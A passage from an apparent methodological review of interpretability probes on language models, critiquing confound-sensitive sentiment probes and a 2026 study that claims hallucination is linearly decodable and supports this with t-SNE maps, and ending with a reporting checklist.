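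Klein tested for this in two language models. In one experiment, Klein trained linear probes to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using data in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe's AUROC was 0.966, and nine probes were statistically equivalent to the best. Klein then used pairs of reviews in which a person had rewritten only the opinion of the food. The rewriting moved those nine probes' service scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between positive and negative reviews. On a plot of the scores, changing only the comments about food would therefore move a review more than halfway to the other class.

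The effect was smaller in biographies, where changing the person's gender moved the scores of equally accurate surgeon-or-nurse probes by 9% to 42% of the gap. When the two properties were uncorrelated in the training data, most of the consistent shift disappeared. The restaurant figures come from only 86 pairs, which two language models had approved as changing the food opinion and nothing else important. Klein also tested only confounds named in advance, so a probe that passes may still depend on one that wasn't tested.

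An analyst can apply part of this method without editing any text by measuring the probe on held-out examples where the label and the suspected confound disagree. On such reviews, the most accurate service probes for Qwen had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.69, so some were no better than guessing. Choosing the probe by this measure instead of overall accuracy reduced its sensitivity to food from 0.69 of the gap to 0.54 and lowered its AUROC by 0.012. The reasoning study had no examples where the label and the confound disagreed.

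### A t-SNE map as proof of geometry

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested whether probes can tell true answers from false ones. The three models were quantised, meaning their weights were stored at reduced precision (here 4 bits) to fit on a small graphics card. Each of the four datasets had 400 items, about half of them true. The benchmark supplied the answers, and the probe read the activation at the last token of each answer. The table gives the linear probes' AUROC on held-out items at the best layer.

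| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.914 | 0.904 | 0.915 |
| HaluEval-QA (questions with a supporting passage) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.921 |
| Synthetic facts | 1.00 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

These are strong results, and small nonlinear probes improved on them by at most 0.01. But each test set has only 80 items, so an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. The synthetic set draws on 78 facts but contains 200 true items, so at least 122 of those items repeat a fact, and the same fact can appear in both training and test data.

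Aiersilan also drew a t-SNE map of Qwen's activations on TruthfulQA, at the layer where the nonlinear probe did best. The paper describes two distinct clusters and concludes that they confirm a geometric separation that is "not an artifact of the linear classifier".

If "artifact" means overfitting, held-out accuracy already addresses the objection, and the map adds nothing. The map is relevant if "artifact" means a separation along one low-variance direction that hardly affects distances. Neighbours that share a label show that truth, or something correlated with it, influences the distances. PCA plots at the same layers also showed the classes apart, which supports this interpretation. But a linear separation along a low-variance direction is just as real, and the probe doesn't need a map to validate it.

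The study judges the clusters by eye. A nearest-neighbour vote would have been more informative, because the linear probe was right on only 81% of held-out answers and the nonlinear probe on 83%. If the vote were no more accurate than that, "distinct clusters" would overstate what the map shows. The size of the gap between clusters on the map doesn't show how distinct they are, since Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can draw the same gap for strong and weak clusters.

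The less separated maps in the study's appendix show how much the choice of layer matters. For these maps, Aiersilan chose layers without a probe, by maximising the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. For six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, this measure peaked at block 0, where the network has looked up the last token but not yet processed the sentence. The classes overlapped heavily in the PCA and t-SNE maps at those layers, and Aiersilan attributes this to the identity of the words.

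Those maps don't contradict the probes, whose best results came from later layers. For Mistral on FEVER, for example, the linear probe reached 0.960 at block 14, while the map shows block 0. But the maps weaken the argument for confirmation in two ways. First, the study uses the same measure of class separation to support the probes, yet in half of the cases that measure is highest where the classes overlap and truth is hardest to see. Second, the clear TruthfulQA maps come from layers where the probes did best, so the labels influenced which maps could serve as confirmation.

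No map of these activations can rule out a surface difference between the true and false answers. A language model wrote HaluEval's false answers, and they may differ from the true ones in style or length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports similar length patterns in HaluEval and other data. In one comparison on answers generated by Llama, average length detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68, about the same as a more complex detector based on activations (0.69). Aiersilan also reports that in Llama's first block, the spread of attention from the last answer token separates true from false HaluEval answers with an AUROC of 0.941. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the passage when it supports the answer, but this early in the network, the answer's length or final token could also produce the difference.

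Length is unlikely to explain everything. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that length alone gives AUROCs of 0.546 on TruthfulQA and 0.610 on HaluEval's dialogue task, both more than 0.34 below those of its probes. This is good evidence against length as the explanation on TruthfulQA, but the dialogue task isn't the question-answering task that Aiersilan used, and length is only one surface feature.

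A broader check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats the best classifier using features of the prompt. *Structured but Silent* (2026) applies a similar test to probes that detect which capabilities a request requires. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes beat a classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points. A similar margin on TruthfulQA would make Aiersilan's interpretation much more convincing.

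The label also doesn't fully match the word "hallucination". The models didn't write the answers, so the probe distinguishes true text from false text that someone else supplied. It may not detect when a model is about to invent something. The study also ran no interventions to test whether the models use the direction.

### A reporting checklist

The table applies a short checklist to the hallucination study.

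| What to report | In the hallucination study |
|---|---|
| Where the labels came from, and what else differs between the classes | Benchmark answers; no comparison of length or wording |
| Held-out accuracy, how the layer was chosen, and how related examples were split | AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000; layers apparently chosen by the same test scores; data split by class, not by question |
| A baseline that uses only the text | None |
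| Accuracy where the label and a likely confound disagree, or on another dataset | None; Aiersilan names transfer between datasets as an important next step |
| The map's method, settings, layer and variation between runs | t-SNE with perplexity 30, and the layers; no comparison of runs |
| Score recovery and neighbourhood measures for the map | None |
| Maps that did not show the expected separation | Yes, including six at block 0 |
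| Interventions, with random directions as a control | None |
| The narrowest conclusion that fits the evidence | A linear rule can distinguish these benchmarks' true answers from their false ones, using activations from these three models |

Repeated runs help find unstable clusters, but agreement between runs doesn't validate a map. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes datasets on which the layouts are extremely stable even though they overfit noise.
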